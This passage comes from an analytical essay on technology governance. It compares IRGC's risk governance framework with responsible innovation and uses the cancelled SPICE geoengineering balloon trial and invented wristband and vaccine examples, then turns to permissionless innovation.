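Social scientists carry out the other part, the concern assessment. They use surveys, focus groups and economic analysis to systematically study people's fears, values and expectations about the hazard. In the mosquito case, they might find that villagers worry less about the gene than about whether the ministry will still pay for bed nets afterwards. They would also ask who gains, who bears the risk and whether opponents are likely to organise.

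A concern assessment is research, so it gives nobody a vote on the decision. Marris and colleagues' focus groups on GM crops came close to being a concern assessment, but they began more than two years after the first cargoes of GM soya were approved. IRGC also tells assessors to look for biases in how people perceive risk, which is reasonable, but an impatient official could use this advice to dismiss any worry as a bias. IRGC itself lists treating people's concerns as irrational among the common failures of risk communication.

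IRGC credits the combination of risk assessment and public deliberation with helping to save the North Sea herring. Regulators had ignored early warnings before the fishery collapsed in 1975. When stocks fell again in 1995, they quickly imposed quotas, drawing on fisheries science and fishermen's concerns, and stocks had recovered by 2003. But regulators who remembered the first collapse might have acted faster anyway.

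Assessors and managers work together in the third phase, characterisation and evaluation. They first describe the state of knowledge about the risk, then judge whether it is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. These categories resemble HSE's three regions but have no numbers attached. IRGC expects the judgement to involve ethics, economics and politics.

IRGC's example of an acceptable risk shows how unreliable that judgement can be. Hackers can break into cars, medical implants and other internet-connected devices, but IRGC reasons that users accept this, "either intentionally or unintentionally", in exchange for convenience. This is Starr's argument from revealed preferences, and Fischhoff's reply applies here too, because someone who doesn't know about a danger has not accepted it.

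If the ministry finds the gene drive tolerable, it moves to management and chooses precautions. It might start with caged mosquitoes, then try a remote island, and monitor both. IRGC also recommends "planned adaptive regulation", in which regulators schedule a review of a rule when they write it and fund research to inform the review. American regulators have used this approach for air quality standards.

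Communication, involvement and attention to context are part of all four phases. IRGC uses L'Aquila, in Italy, as a warning about communication. Small tremors worried residents there in 2009. Scientists met and told the authorities that the evidence was uncertain, but the authorities told residents to stay calm because no major earthquake was coming. One struck six days after the meeting. A court sentenced members of the expert commission to prison for manslaughter, but higher courts later cleared the scientists.

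### Who gets invited?

IRGC's most distinctive rule links the number of participants to the kind of risk. Renn's team paired each kind of risk with its own form of discussion, or "discourse". *Risk Communication and Stakeholder Involvement* (2011), a set of slides on the European Commission's website, sets out the same scheme.

| Main feature of the risk | Discourse | Who takes part | What they try to settle |
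|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Instrumental | Regulators and industry experts | The most cost-effective way to control it |
| Complex | Epistemic | The same people and outside scientists | What causes what, and how strong the evidence is |
| Uncertain | Reflective | All of these and the people affected | How cautious to be |
| Ambiguous | Participative | All of these and civil society | What is at stake and whose values should count |

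IRGC calls a risk simple when its causes are familiar and few people object to the remedy, as with car accidents and seat belts. A risk is complex when its causes are hard to trace, as when a failure spreads through an electricity grid. It is uncertain when the data are missing or poor, and ambiguous when people see it differently. IRGC's use of "ambiguous" is broader than Stirling's because it includes disagreement about likelihood.

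Ambiguity can concern what the facts mean as well as what people value. If a phone's radiation makes brain cells more active, scientists may agree on the measurement but disagree about whether the effect is harmful. Or they may agree that something is harmful but disagree about whether anyone should tolerate it.

The ministry could place the gene drive on any of the upper three rungs. If it calls the risk complex, it will invite outside geneticists and ecologists to work out how the gene would spread. If it calls the risk uncertain, it will also invite villagers from the release area and groups that speak for malaria patients. They would consider how much chance of lasting ecological damage they would accept for less malaria, a choice that scientists can inform but can't make for them.

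If the ministry decides that the risk is ambiguous, it has to open the discussion to people who may never encounter the mosquitoes, such as religious groups and conservationists. They could ask whether anyone should redesign a wild species. IRGC describes gene drives as highly uncertain but recommends an inclusive public discussion, which suggests that it also considers their risks ambiguous.

Organisers have different methods for each type of discourse. For an epistemic discourse, they can use a "group Delphi", in which experts are split at random into groups of three or four to estimate the risk. The groups whose estimates differ most from the rest then defend their figures before everyone. The organisers reshuffle the groups and repeat the exercise until the estimates stop changing much. Round tables and mediation suit a reflective discourse, while a participative one might use panels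 of citizens chosen by lot. Renn is doubtful about public hearings, which are cheap but tend to harden positions.

IRGC wants officials to choose a process that suits the issue. A citizens' panel on seat belts would waste time, and leaving an ethical dispute to toxicologists risks the kind of trouble Europe had over GM crops.

### Can an open process reach a decision?

Critics of participation often suspect that it never ends. Renn and Schweizer (2008), who take this concern seriously in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, divide decision-making into inclusion, which settles who and what to consider, and closure, which narrows the options to a result. They note that more participants and viewpoints make closure harder, and that some participants may gain if the process collapses.

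They propose designing the process so that each group contributes what it is competent to contribute, and connecting the result to the people who will carry it out. Participants should help frame the problem and have fair chances to speak, and organisers should treat people's time as scarce.

Planners in the northern Black Forest, in southern Germany, tried a procedure of this kind from 1994 to 1996. Renn had helped to design the method. The region had to decide what to do with its rubbish, and the work went in two stages:

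1. A round table of interest groups drew up policies to reduce waste, assessed how much the region could recycle and chose a technology for processing the rest.
2. About 200 citizens, drawn by lot from the places that might host the plants, formed ten panels and looked for a site.

All ten panels recommended a small, modern incinerator in the middle of the region's largest town. They wanted residents to see it and remember to throw away less. They also thought it fair to burden the people who produced the most waste, and expected that a plant near the politicians' offices would meet its environmental standards.

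This result was remarkable because people usually oppose incinerators near their homes. Still, only 5% to 10% of the people drawn for such panels normally agree to take part, and those who do may be more cooperative than their neighbours. The panels could also only recommend a site. According to Renn, independent evaluators found that projects using the method largely met their aims, including public acceptance.

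A round table in the Swiss canton of Basel discussed where to draw the lines between acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risks. Industry, officials, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups took part, with a professional mediator. They struggled to agree, but eventually settled on limits for a fixed period, with the shared understanding that these would tighten if better safety measures became available. HSE had set its British limits itself, after public comment and with no expiry date.

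Both cases predate the IRGC framework, so they support the ideas behind it more than the procedure. Since 2005, large institutions have mostly used the framework as guidance. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff drew on it for a risk manual, the Health Council of the Netherlands adopted its description of risk governance in a report on nanotechnology, and SAFE FOODS, an EU-funded research project, adapted it for the European Food Safety Authority. IRGC's list of users shows that the framework has been influential, but gives little information about whether it changed their decisions.

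The successes were also local. Renn and Schweizer acknowledge that trust grows more easily when people know each other and the issue is local, and that consensus is much harder to reach on a subject such as biodiversity. Combining risk assessment with public deliberation would be harder for a gene drive that crosses borders than for an incinerator.

### Who decides what kind of risk it is?

An official has to classify a risk before she can use the table of discourses. Under the IRGC framework, the assessors and managers, who will usually be scientists and civil servants, classify it together. Their decision determines whether anyone else takes part in the discussion, so a ministry that would rather not debate the ethics of gene drives has a reason to classify them as merely complex.

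Honest experts can also disagree about how to classify a risk. Renn has described nuclear energy as highly complex and highly ambiguous but with relatively little uncertainty, whereas Stirling's standard example of uncertainty is a nuclear meltdown. The public would take part in either case, because the ambiguity is reason enough to involve them. The disagreement could, however, affect how regulators manage reactors, since IRGC recommends precaution mainly for uncertain risks.

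Hindsight makes classification look easier than it is. IRGC uses GM crops to illustrate ambiguity, but it chose that example after Europeans had been arguing about the crops for years. The officials who wrote the 1990 directive believed that experts could assess the crops one at a time. Using IRGC's table, they would probably have classified the crops as "complex" or "uncertain" and would not have invited the people who later asked who needed them.

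IRGC has some protection against this. Interested groups take part in pre-assessment, the concern assessment should pick up signs of conflict, and officials can move a risk to a higher rung if experts find more disagreement than they expected. The National Research Council had likewise advised agencies to diagnose the situation before choosing a process. These safeguards depend on somebody looking for a controversy before it is obvious. Letting excluded groups challenge the classification would help.

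Van Asselt and Renn's *Risk governance* (2011) puts less weight on sorting risks. It proposes three principles: communication and inclusion, integration, and reflection. Roughly, the people concerned should talk to each other and take part, their knowledge and values should inform one judgement, and they should think together about how much caution is right instead of following a routine. Officials could apply these principles before classifying any risks. But the principles are meant particularly for uncertain, complex or ambiguous risks, so someone still has to decide which risks are simple. A busy official would also find the principles harder to follow than a table.

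### When do purposes and alternatives come up?

IRGC considers what a technology is for. In its example of self-driving cars, pre-assessment includes asking why some people want to develop them and what the benefits would be. It also calls for researchers, regulators and society to decide at the evaluation stage whether to use gene drives at all.

However, the procedure starts with a risk, and usually with a technology that somebody already wants to use. IRGC says the framework concentrates on managing negative and unintended consequences. Whether something else could do the job, and how the risks would compare, comes up only in the third phase. By then the ministry would have a thorough appraisal of its mosquitoes and perhaps nothing comparable on bed nets or vaccines.

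The ministry could avoid this by starting from malaria and appraising all the remedies together. The Black Forest planners similarly began with the region's waste, so the round table had considered reducing and recycling it before anyone looked for an incinerator site. Officials using the IRGC framework can start this way, but it doesn't require them to.

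## What does responsible innovation ask beyond risk?

Advocates of responsible innovation want people to ask what a technology is for before they list its risks, and they want the innovators to ask it of themselves. Owen, Stilgoe, Macnaghten and colleagues made the case in their 2013 framework. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators usually need evidence of harm before they restrict a product.
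2. Nobody has such evidence about a technology that is really new.
3. If they wait for the evidence, they run into Collingridge's dilemma and may act too late.
4. Innovators therefore can't meet their responsibilities just by obeying existing rules and paying for any damage afterwards.

People usually assign responsibility after the fact. After an accident, a court asks who caused it and whether they could have foreseen it. By that standard, the chemists who introduced CFCs around 1930 bear little blame for the damage to the ozone layer. Owen and colleagues add a forward-looking responsibility, made up of care and a readiness to respond, which is closer to what a parent owes a child. It would have required the chemists to keep investigating where the CFCs went and to be ready to replace them, but not to predict ozone loss.

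A researcher can do little of this alone, since funders choose the projects and companies choose what to sell. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten therefore call for "collective" stewardship. Macnaghten's *The Making of Responsible Innovation* (2020) argues that governments have historically let market forces determine what good a technology should do.

Owen and colleagues would begin with the future that people want innovation to bring about. They would still ask about risks, but they would also examine the promised benefits, which a safety regulator may never check. On this view, "What are the risks?" is a poor first question because it takes the product for granted. If the only test is whether a product is too dangerous, a safe but pointless one will pass.

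### Products, processes and purposes

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten sort the questions into three groups. They drew on a review of 17 British public dialogues about science and technology, so the questions reflect what members of the public asked. The right-hand column below applies the questions to an invented product, a sensor that raises the alarm when an elderly person falls at home.

| | Some general questions | Questions about the fall sensor |
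|---|---|---|
| Product | Who gets the benefits and who bears the risks? What other effects might there be? What might we never know? | How many falls does it miss? Will neighbours stop calling round? |
| Process | Who sets the standards? Who takes part? Who is responsible if things go wrong? | Did anyone over 80 help to design it? Who answers for a missed fall? |
| Purpose | Why are researchers doing this? What will they gain? What are the alternatives? | Is it meant to keep people independent, or to let a council cut home visits? Would the money do more good if it paid for carers? |

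A risk assessor would answer part of the first row by measuring how many falls the sensor misses. Regulators deal with some of the second through liability law and technical standards. Usually only the company and its customers deal with the third.

Making a product safer won't necessarily answer an objection to its purpose. A council will have to keep sending carers if its fall sensor misses one fall in five, but it can stop the visits if the sensor misses none, and people who feared losing their only visitor will then have more reason to object.

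Risk assessors mostly study side effects, but Owen (2018), in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris*, argues that governance must cover intent as well as risks and unintended consequences. He was writing about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, in which changing the climate is the goal rather than a side effect.

### What the four dimensions require

People can answer a list of questions without acting on the answers, so Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe four dimensions of responsible innovation, each of which gives a project team something to do.

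Anticipation means systematically asking "what if?" The sensor company would write scenarios, including some in which the product works well and becomes so cheap that councils insist on it. The aim isn't to predict which scenario will come true. The company should also be realistic about the benefits, because exaggerated promises can commit a funder to a technology before anyone has tested it.

Reflexivity means that the people running a project examine their own assumptions and commitments. Engineers may assume, for example, that elderly people fear falling most, when many are more afraid of having to leave their homes. People rarely notice such assumptions without help, so some laboratories have invited a social scientist to work beside the researchers and ask why they do things as they do. Funders have to examine their own assumptions too. IRGC's concern assessment, by contrast, leaves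 the innovators' beliefs largely unexamined.

Inclusion means involving users, interested organisations and the wider public while the project can still change. The company might hold discussion groups with elderly people and their families, or appoint some of them to the committee that sets its priorities. A survey about the colour of the finished sensor would come too late to change much.

Responsiveness means that the project can change direction, or stop, because of what it has learned. *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) describes it as being answerable to outside questions and flexible enough to adjust. In practice, somebody needs the authority to halt the work. The company also needs to hold back some of its money, because a firm that has already ordered 50,000 sensors may sell them regardless of what it hears.

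Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, summarises the authors' warning against adopting only some of these dimensions. The warning makes sense, because consulting people wastes their time if the team can't change its plans, and a team that changes direction without consulting anyone may just be following its investors. EPSRC turned the four dimensions into instructions for the researchers it funds: anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

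### Von Schomberg's "right impacts"

The four dimensions cover how to run a project but not which purposes are good. René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked for the European Commission, argued that research should aim at the "right impacts", and that Europeans had already agreed on these in the Treaty on European Union. The treaty's aims include sustainable development, social justice, equality and a high level of environmental protection. A funder could use these aims to choose broad challenges, such as an ageing population, and then ask applicants how their work would help.

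This gives a reviewer a standard to apply. Under the four dimensions alone, the sensor company might run its meetings well and still develop a product that benefits nobody. A reviewer using von Schomberg's standard could reject that product for failing to serve an agreed aim.

But the treaty also commits the EU to a highly competitive economy and to scientific and technological advance, and it does not rank its aims. A reviewer could cite it to support the sensor because it helps elderly people, or to oppose the sensor because it threatens their privacy. The agreed values work better as limits. One of von Schomberg's examples is a system of electronic patient records that the Dutch Senate rejected in 2011 over privacy, after years of development. Its designers could have known from the start that Europeans have a right to privacy. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten rely more on deliberation to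 decide what the right impacts are, which suits cases where people accept the same values but disagree about what follows from them.

### A balloon, a hose and two baths of water

The best-known test of the four dimensions is a British project called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by putting particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. SPICE's researchers wanted to know whether people could do the same deliberately. They studied which particles would work best, how to get them into the stratosphere and how they would affect the climate.

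The project came out of a "sandpit" in March 2010, a workshop where researchers devise projects and mentors help decide which to fund. EPSRC, the main funder, contributed to a grant of £1.6 million. One design for delivering the particles was a 20-kilometre hose held up by a giant helium balloon. The engineers needed to know how such a hose would move in the wind, so they planned a trial with a balloon at a height of one kilometre, pumping water instead of particles.

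The trial would have released about 150 litres of water, or two baths' worth, over a deserted field. The balloon might have broken loose or got in the way of an aircraft, but engineers know how to manage these familiar hazards. The project had passed ethical review, and Macnaghten describes its risk as negligible.

It was nevertheless controversial, because it would have taken research on this kind of geoengineering out of the laboratory. In an open letter to the minister responsible for climate policy, campaign groups called it a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions. They thought other countries would conclude that Britain was preparing an alternative and not negotiating in good faith.

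EPSRC and the other research councils withheld money for the trial until it had been through a stage gate. An independent panel met in June 2011 to judge the trial against five criteria. Its members were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact wording of the criteria, and Macnaghten lists the results.

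| Criterion, in short | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The trial is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks, which are acceptable | Passed |
| 2. The trial complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| 3. The team has taken advice and can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending further work |
| 4. The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and has a way to review them as information emerges | Passed, pending further work |
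| 5. The team has identified ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses | Passed, pending further work |

A conventional regulator would have recognised the first two criteria. The other three come from responsible innovation, and the panel asked for more on each: a plan for communicating with people near the site, a "living document" on the risks, ethics and social aspects of the research, and talks with interested groups such as environmental organisations.

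### What the public thought of the trial

The panel already had evidence about the general public. The research councils had commissioned workshops for the stage gate, and Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011) reported on these workshops in *Public engagement on geoengineering research*. Recruiters in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham invited people to discuss responses to climate change, without mentioning geoengineering. Thirty-two people took part, each for a day and a half. On the first day they learned about several kinds of geoengineering. On the second they learned about the trial, wrote down their questions and put them to a member of the SPICE team.

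Almost all the participants were willing to let the trial go ahead, provided it was safe and the researchers were open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. Some doubted that a one-kilometre hose could reveal much about a twenty-kilometre one. Others wondered why anyone was testing a delivery system before knowing whether the technique worked, and one thought this might be a waste of money. Participants also asked who would control the full-scale system and who would be accountable if it went wrong.

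Pidgeon and colleagues describe this as "reluctant acceptance". The participants had given a conditional yes, so public opposition doesn't explain why the panel held the trial back. The panel accepted the workshops as meeting the public half of the fifth criterion, but it still needed the other half, the views of organised groups. The workshops had deliberately left these groups out so that people with settled opinions would not dominate.

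Thirty-two people in one country could not represent everyone whose weather might change. Their willingness may also have depended on the trial being presented to them as limited research. Macnaghten reports that members of seven later discussion groups, which considered the technology itself, were much more uneasy. They expected its effects to become clear only once somebody used it, so they did not trust the boundary between research and deployment. They also doubted that a democracy could govern a technology that gives dissenters no way to opt out, since it would cool the whole planet.

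### The postponement

In mid-September 2011, the SPICE team publicly announced the trial before it had met the outstanding criteria. The trial was due in October, but a six-month delay, which the panel had recommended, was announced on 29 September so that the team could consult interested groups.

ETC Group, an environmental organisation that had campaigned against the trial, claimed credit for the delay. According to the blog Geoengineering Politics (2011), the project's leader, the University of Bristol volcanologist Matthew Watson, attributed it to concerns from a wider range of people. In *Testbed delay* (2011), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, Watson wrote that the scientists and engineers supported the decision. He thought outside groups should set most of the terms of the discussion. Early talks were awkward because environmental groups worried that taking part would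 look like an endorsement.

Macnaghten and Owen (2011), in *Good governance for geoengineering*, admitted that the process had started too late. They thought the stage gate should have existed before anyone conceived the project, and that nobody should have announced a trial date until the trial had met the criteria. Watson broadly agreed in *Good governance for geoengineering* (The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011), but added that the team had needed clearer signals from the panel.

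### Why did the balloon never fly?

The team cancelled the trial in May 2012. Watson gave his reasons in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, and stressed that some colleagues disagreed with them:

- There were no international agreements on such research, so even a harmless demonstration seemed to him "somewhat premature".
- Somebody had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before SPICE was proposed, and most of the team had not known the details.
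- Discussing these matters properly would take time, and the trial's results would be less useful to the project the longer it waited. Another postponement would amount to cancellation.

The patent application covered equipment for carrying solid particles to the stratosphere and dispersing them from a balloon or airship. According to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, the applicants were Peter Davidson, a consultant, and two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne. Hunt was one of SPICE's investigators. Davidson had been a mentor at the sandpit, but according to Cressey's *Canceled*, he said he had left the room for discussions of SPICE.

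The team members had agreed not to profit from their results, and they learned the details of the application only a year into the project. Watson called it a potentially significant conflict of interest and said it had caused him and others "significant discomfort". Davidson replied that EPSRC had known he might have some intellectual property. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* also reports that the funders heard of the potential conflict before awarding the grant. Cressey found no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly, and Hunt promised any income would go to charities.

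Hunt explained the cancellation differently. EPSRC had still not let the trial through the stage gate, and he said the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, the climate scientist who directed the sandpit, also thought the lack of stage-gate approval was reason enough to postpone the trial. But Pidgeon and colleagues name the patent as the main cause, and *A charter for geoengineering* reports that Watson considered it a decisive factor.

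Some engineers found these reasons weak. Stephen Salter, an emeritus professor at the University of Edinburgh, wrote on a mailing list that a patent stops other people from profiting but not from doing research. He added that the team could have learned a lot by pumping water up to the balloon without releasing any. He was right about patents, but the team worried that the public would suspect the researchers of seeking personal gain.

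Watson's point about international agreements also needs some qualification. In 2010 the parties to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity had urged governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small, controlled scientific studies. That decision was not binding and included no procedure for approving a trial. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, review the years 2006 to 2024 and argue that the field has had more governance than people usually assume. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, was still calling for inclusive and accountable oversight thirteen years after the cancellation.

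### Two assessments of the same trial

| | Risk assessment | Responsible innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A balloon, a hose and 150 litres of water | The same trial as a possible step towards cooling the planet |
| Possible harms | A stray balloon, a falling hose, a collision with an aircraft | These, plus weaker efforts to cut emissions, and changed weather abroad if anyone used the full system |
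| People concerned | The crew, the neighbours and pilots | Anyone whose climate might change |
| Result in 2011 | Go ahead | Wait |

A risk assessor could try to cover the second column by adding a scenario in which the trial leads to full-scale use. Its probability would depend on how governments and voters behaved over decades, which can't be measured by testing a hose. People also disagree about whether to count the scenario as a harm, which Stirling would call ambiguity. Hunt, who hoped nobody would ever need geoengineering, saw the research as an insurance policy, while the campaigners saw it as a reason for governments to relax.

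It is also unclear how much closer the trial would have brought full-scale use. Watson noted that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere, so the hose would not have provided a new capability. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's study of geoengineering, doubted that the hose would work, and a trial might have proved him right. Hunt feared that without early research, governments would be left managing a crisis. None of the five criteria required anyone to consider what might be lost by not going ahead.

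### What does the case prove?

The postponement is the clearest evidence that responsible innovation can change a decision. The panel had accepted that the trial was safe and legal, but it recommended waiting because of the other three criteria. If safety and legality had been the only criteria, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011. The campaign against the trial may have made the recommendation easier to accept, but EPSRC had set up the stage gate before the public announcement.

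The cancellation is weaker evidence. The panel never concluded that the trial was wrong, and the researchers called it off themselves. Watson's wish for international rules and more discussion is close to what the stage gate was meant to encourage. But a conflict of interest could embarrass any publicly funded project, and Hunt's complaint was mostly about delay. The team also continued the rest of SPICE, including its modelling and laboratory work, and Hunt's group flew kites, without water, to study how wind affects the string.

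Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten concluded that their approach had materially influenced the direction of the SPICE project. They had worked alongside the project and were partly judging their own scheme, but the postponement supports at least this conclusion.

The stage gate handled the patent less well. Pidgeon and colleagues list "Who owns it?" among the main questions for early public engagement, and "What will they gain?" is a standard question about purpose. Neither question was among the five criteria. The third required the team to explain its purpose clearly, but not to disclose who stood to profit. If the panel had asked these questions, the whole team might have learned about the patent application before it announced the trial.

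## What does responsible innovation leave out?

The members of the public who discussed the SPICE balloon left others to decide whether it was safe. That was easy enough because the trial would release only water. Responsible innovation helps less with a project that almost everyone likes but that could, with bad luck, kill many people.

### A wristband and a vaccine

Suppose a public funder has to decide on two proposals. (Both are invented, and so are their figures.)

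A team wants to test a wristband that tells a warehouse manager how hard each employee is working. Forty volunteers would wear it for a month. The wristband can't injure them, though perhaps ten would sleep badly because of the monitoring. Their trade union thinks no employer should have this device.

The other team wants to develop a vaccine against a virus that kills 3,000 people a year, and hardly anyone objects. But the laboratory would spend five years growing strains that spread more easily than the natural virus. Analysts estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an escape that kills a million people.

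| | Wristband | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based governance | Go ahead, because the hazard is trivial | Stop, or add precautions until the chance of an escape is below a stated limit |
| Responsible innovation | Wait, and ask why managers want it and what the workers think | Discuss what might go wrong, then probably go ahead with wide support |

Advocates of responsible innovation would discuss an escape, but none of their four dimensions includes a way to decide how much weight to give it.

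### How small a chance is small enough?

A risk assessor would first multiply a million deaths by 1 in 100,000 to get an expected toll of ten deaths a year, then compare the laboratory's risk with a limit. HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, which the laboratory easily meets. But a million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50. If the regulator wants the permitted frequency to fall in proportion to the deaths, the limit becomes 1 in 100 million a year, and the laboratory's risk is 1,000 times higher than that.

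Choosing that rule is a value judgement, but once the regulator has made it, the laboratory knows how far it must reduce the risk before it can start.

The assessor can also compare the two projects. If a month of bad sleep reduces someone's health by a twentieth, ten bad sleepers lose about 0.04 years of healthy life in total. If each death from the virus takes away 40 years of life, the laboratory can be expected to take away 400 years of life for every year it operates, nearly 10,000 times as much. The laboratory would still be almost a hundred times as dangerous if the analysts' figure for the chance of an escape were a hundred times too high. That margin matters because, as advocates of responsible innovation could point out, nobody really knows the chance of an escape. The comparison leaves out the union's main objection, which is about dignity more than sleep.

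Some advocates have tried to supply the missing standard. Foley, Bernstein and Wiek (2016), in *Towards an alignment of activities, aspirations and stakeholders for responsible innovation*, complain that calls for responsible innovation rarely address "to what end?" They want innovators to aim at sustainability, including justice for future generations. This would help a funder choose between projects. But they concede that such aspirations don't necessarily require or forbid any particular outcome, so the vaccine team could share all of them and still not know whether 1 in 100,000 is low enough.

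A better reply is that responsible innovation was never meant to replace safety limits. Rodríguez and Urueña (2025), in *Innovación y democratización en la política de CTI “responsable” de la Unión Europea*, write that the more democratic supporters of responsible innovation consider regulation necessary but insufficient. This is reasonable, but it relies on risk-based governance to determine when to stop.

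### Can anyone enforce it?

Reflexivity is part of responsible innovation, but no inspector can order a research team to be reflexive. By contrast, if a factory owner refuses to fit a guard to a machine, an inspector can order it and a court can impose a fine.

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, had a chance to turn responsible innovation into something close to a duty, because it made "responsible research and innovation" a priority across all its activities. But Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) found in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values* that most parts of the programme left it out of the criteria for judging proposals. Applicants therefore had little reason to take it seriously. Members of the same team argued in Science|Business' *Needed* that including societal values and ethics should be mandatory.

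Inspectors can enforce only what they can check. They could confirm that the wristband team had held a workshop with warehouse workers, but not that the team had been willing to drop the wristband. The Commission had already reduced responsible innovation to six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. Rodríguez and Urueña argue that this turned responsibility into a checklist and made it harder to raise larger questions about what research is for.

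### What if people still disagree?

The workshop could easily end in stalemate, with the union opposed, the warehouse company in favour and a safety charity hoping the device will detect exhaustion. Responsible innovation has no voting rule or tie-break to settle such a disagreement.

Foley and colleagues see further dangers in relying on process. Decision-makers may ignore the participants, or a self-interested group may take over the discussion at the expense of people who are absent. Leaving people out is a particular problem for the vaccine, because an escaped virus could kill people in countries where nobody was consulted.

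Better facilitation would solve only some of this. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), which draws on 70 "moral imagination" workshops, lists 24 ways such exercises fail. Four involve conflicts between good aims. For example, participants need to respect a facilitator's authority, but the facilitator's expertise can create a hierarchy that makes the workshop less inclusive.

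Defenders can answer that deliberation should inform a decision that a funder or minister still makes, as happened at the SPICE stage gate. This ends the argument, but only by leaving the result to the funder's discretion. Risk-based governance also has to deal with disagreement, but a published limit such as HSE's can do so once for many projects.

### Companies that don't need a grant

EPSRC could hold back the SPICE trial because it funded the trial. If the wristband company has its own money, it doesn't need a funder's approval and only has to obey the law on employment and personal data.

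Public funders control a fairly small part of research. Horizon 2020 had nearly €80 billion for seven years, or about €11 billion a year. According to the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014), 12 companies that were lobbying the EU at the time had a combined research budget of €21 billion a year.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, thinks responsible innovation has reached companies. In a 2017 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he pointed to "privacy by design", "security by design" and the many codes of practice that US agencies had drawn up with industry for products such as drones and medical devices. He was puzzled that scholars of responsible innovation had not claimed these as successes.

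These successes are limited because such codes mostly cover how to build a product, and seldom whether anyone should build it. The wristband company could encrypt every worker's records and still sell the device to every warehouse in the country.

### Does it change research?

The largest body of evidence is about whether researchers have taken up responsible innovation. Novitzky and colleagues read Horizon 2020's policy documents, interviewed 257 people from seven stakeholder groups, and searched the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for keywords linked to the six keys. They found that the idea was prominent in general policy statements, weaker in calls for proposals and largely absent when reviewers judged applications. They also found that people often used the term without understanding it. They cite a survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 funding, the vast majority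 of whom did not know the concept.

A keyword search can miss good practice, since a team may consult patients for years without writing "public engagement" in its objectives. Novitzky and colleagues say that researchers who don't know the term aren't necessarily irresponsible. They also call the progress "nontrivial". About €1.88 billion had gone to more than 1,100 projects related to some aspect of responsible innovation, though this was only about 2% of the budget. The study shows what people knew and wrote, which may differ from what they did in the laboratory.

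Closer observation of researchers gives more encouraging results. Foley and colleagues cite several studies in which humanities scholars joined laboratories and got scientists to reflect on the values behind their decisions. But scientists can reflect on their values without changing their experiments. The postponement of the SPICE trial is stronger evidence that a decision changed, though it is only one case. None of this work compares similar projects with and without responsible innovation, so it can't show how much the practice changes what researchers produce.

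Such a comparison would be hard to design because researchers don't agree on what they would be testing. Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible innovation scholarship*, reviewed just over 300 articles from the first ten years of the field's main journal. They list dozens of related approaches, from citizen science to "slow innovation", and call the concept "underdetermined, contested". As editors they welcome this variety, but a funder has to choose a version before it can find out whether the practice works.

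### Delay has victims too

Thierer is best known for defending "permissionless innovation". Under this policy, people may try out new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. If problems develop, society deals with them later. He regards the policy as a preference for green lights over red ones, and says its supporters often don't want to abolish any laws.

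Someone might hold this view for moral as well as commercial reasons, as the vaccine example shows. Suppose the project has a one in ten chance of success. Since the virus kills 3,000 people a year, each year of delay would lead to 300 more deaths on average, and a two-year public consultation would lead to 600. The expected number of deaths from an escape over the five years is 50, so even a consultation that removed that danger entirely would lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

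Deaths caused by delay are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people an earlier vaccine would have saved. A funder that adds a stage gate should have to estimate how many deaths the delay would cause.

However, the calculation depends on its least certain figure, the probability of an escape. If an escape were twelve times as likely as the analysts think, the two tolls would be equal, and an error of that size is quite possible for an accident that has never happened. The regulator might also refuse to let one laboratory risk a million lives, whatever the average toll.

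Thierer relies on lawsuits, insurers, consumer agencies and damaged reputations to correct mistakes. These should work fairly well for the wristband, because workers can sue and the company can withdraw the product. They would not work for the virus, because no company could compensate the families of a million people and nobody could withdraw the virus once it had spread. Thierer's exception for serious harm might cover the laboratory, but, as in Collingridge's dilemma, somebody would have to make the compelling case before the accident, when there is the least evidence.

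Defenders of responsible innovation mostly deny that they want to slow innovation down. Thierer quotes Walter Valdivia and David Guston, who wrote in 2015 that it "is not a doctrine of regulation" and that it gives researchers and businesses more options. Von Schomberg adds that it can reduce "the human cost of trial and error", since haste can also kill people. But Thierer also quotes Grace Eden, Marina Jirotka and Bernd Stahl, who say that it favours incremental over radical innovation, and the stage gate plainly slowed SPICE. Advocates would do better to admit that their approach sometimes causes delay and argue that some delays are worth it.

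The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thierer is happy for companies to consult the public and question their own assumptions voluntarily, but he objects to making this a formal condition for going ahead. Without some such condition, though, nobody outside the wristband company could make it stop.

### Europe's innovation principle

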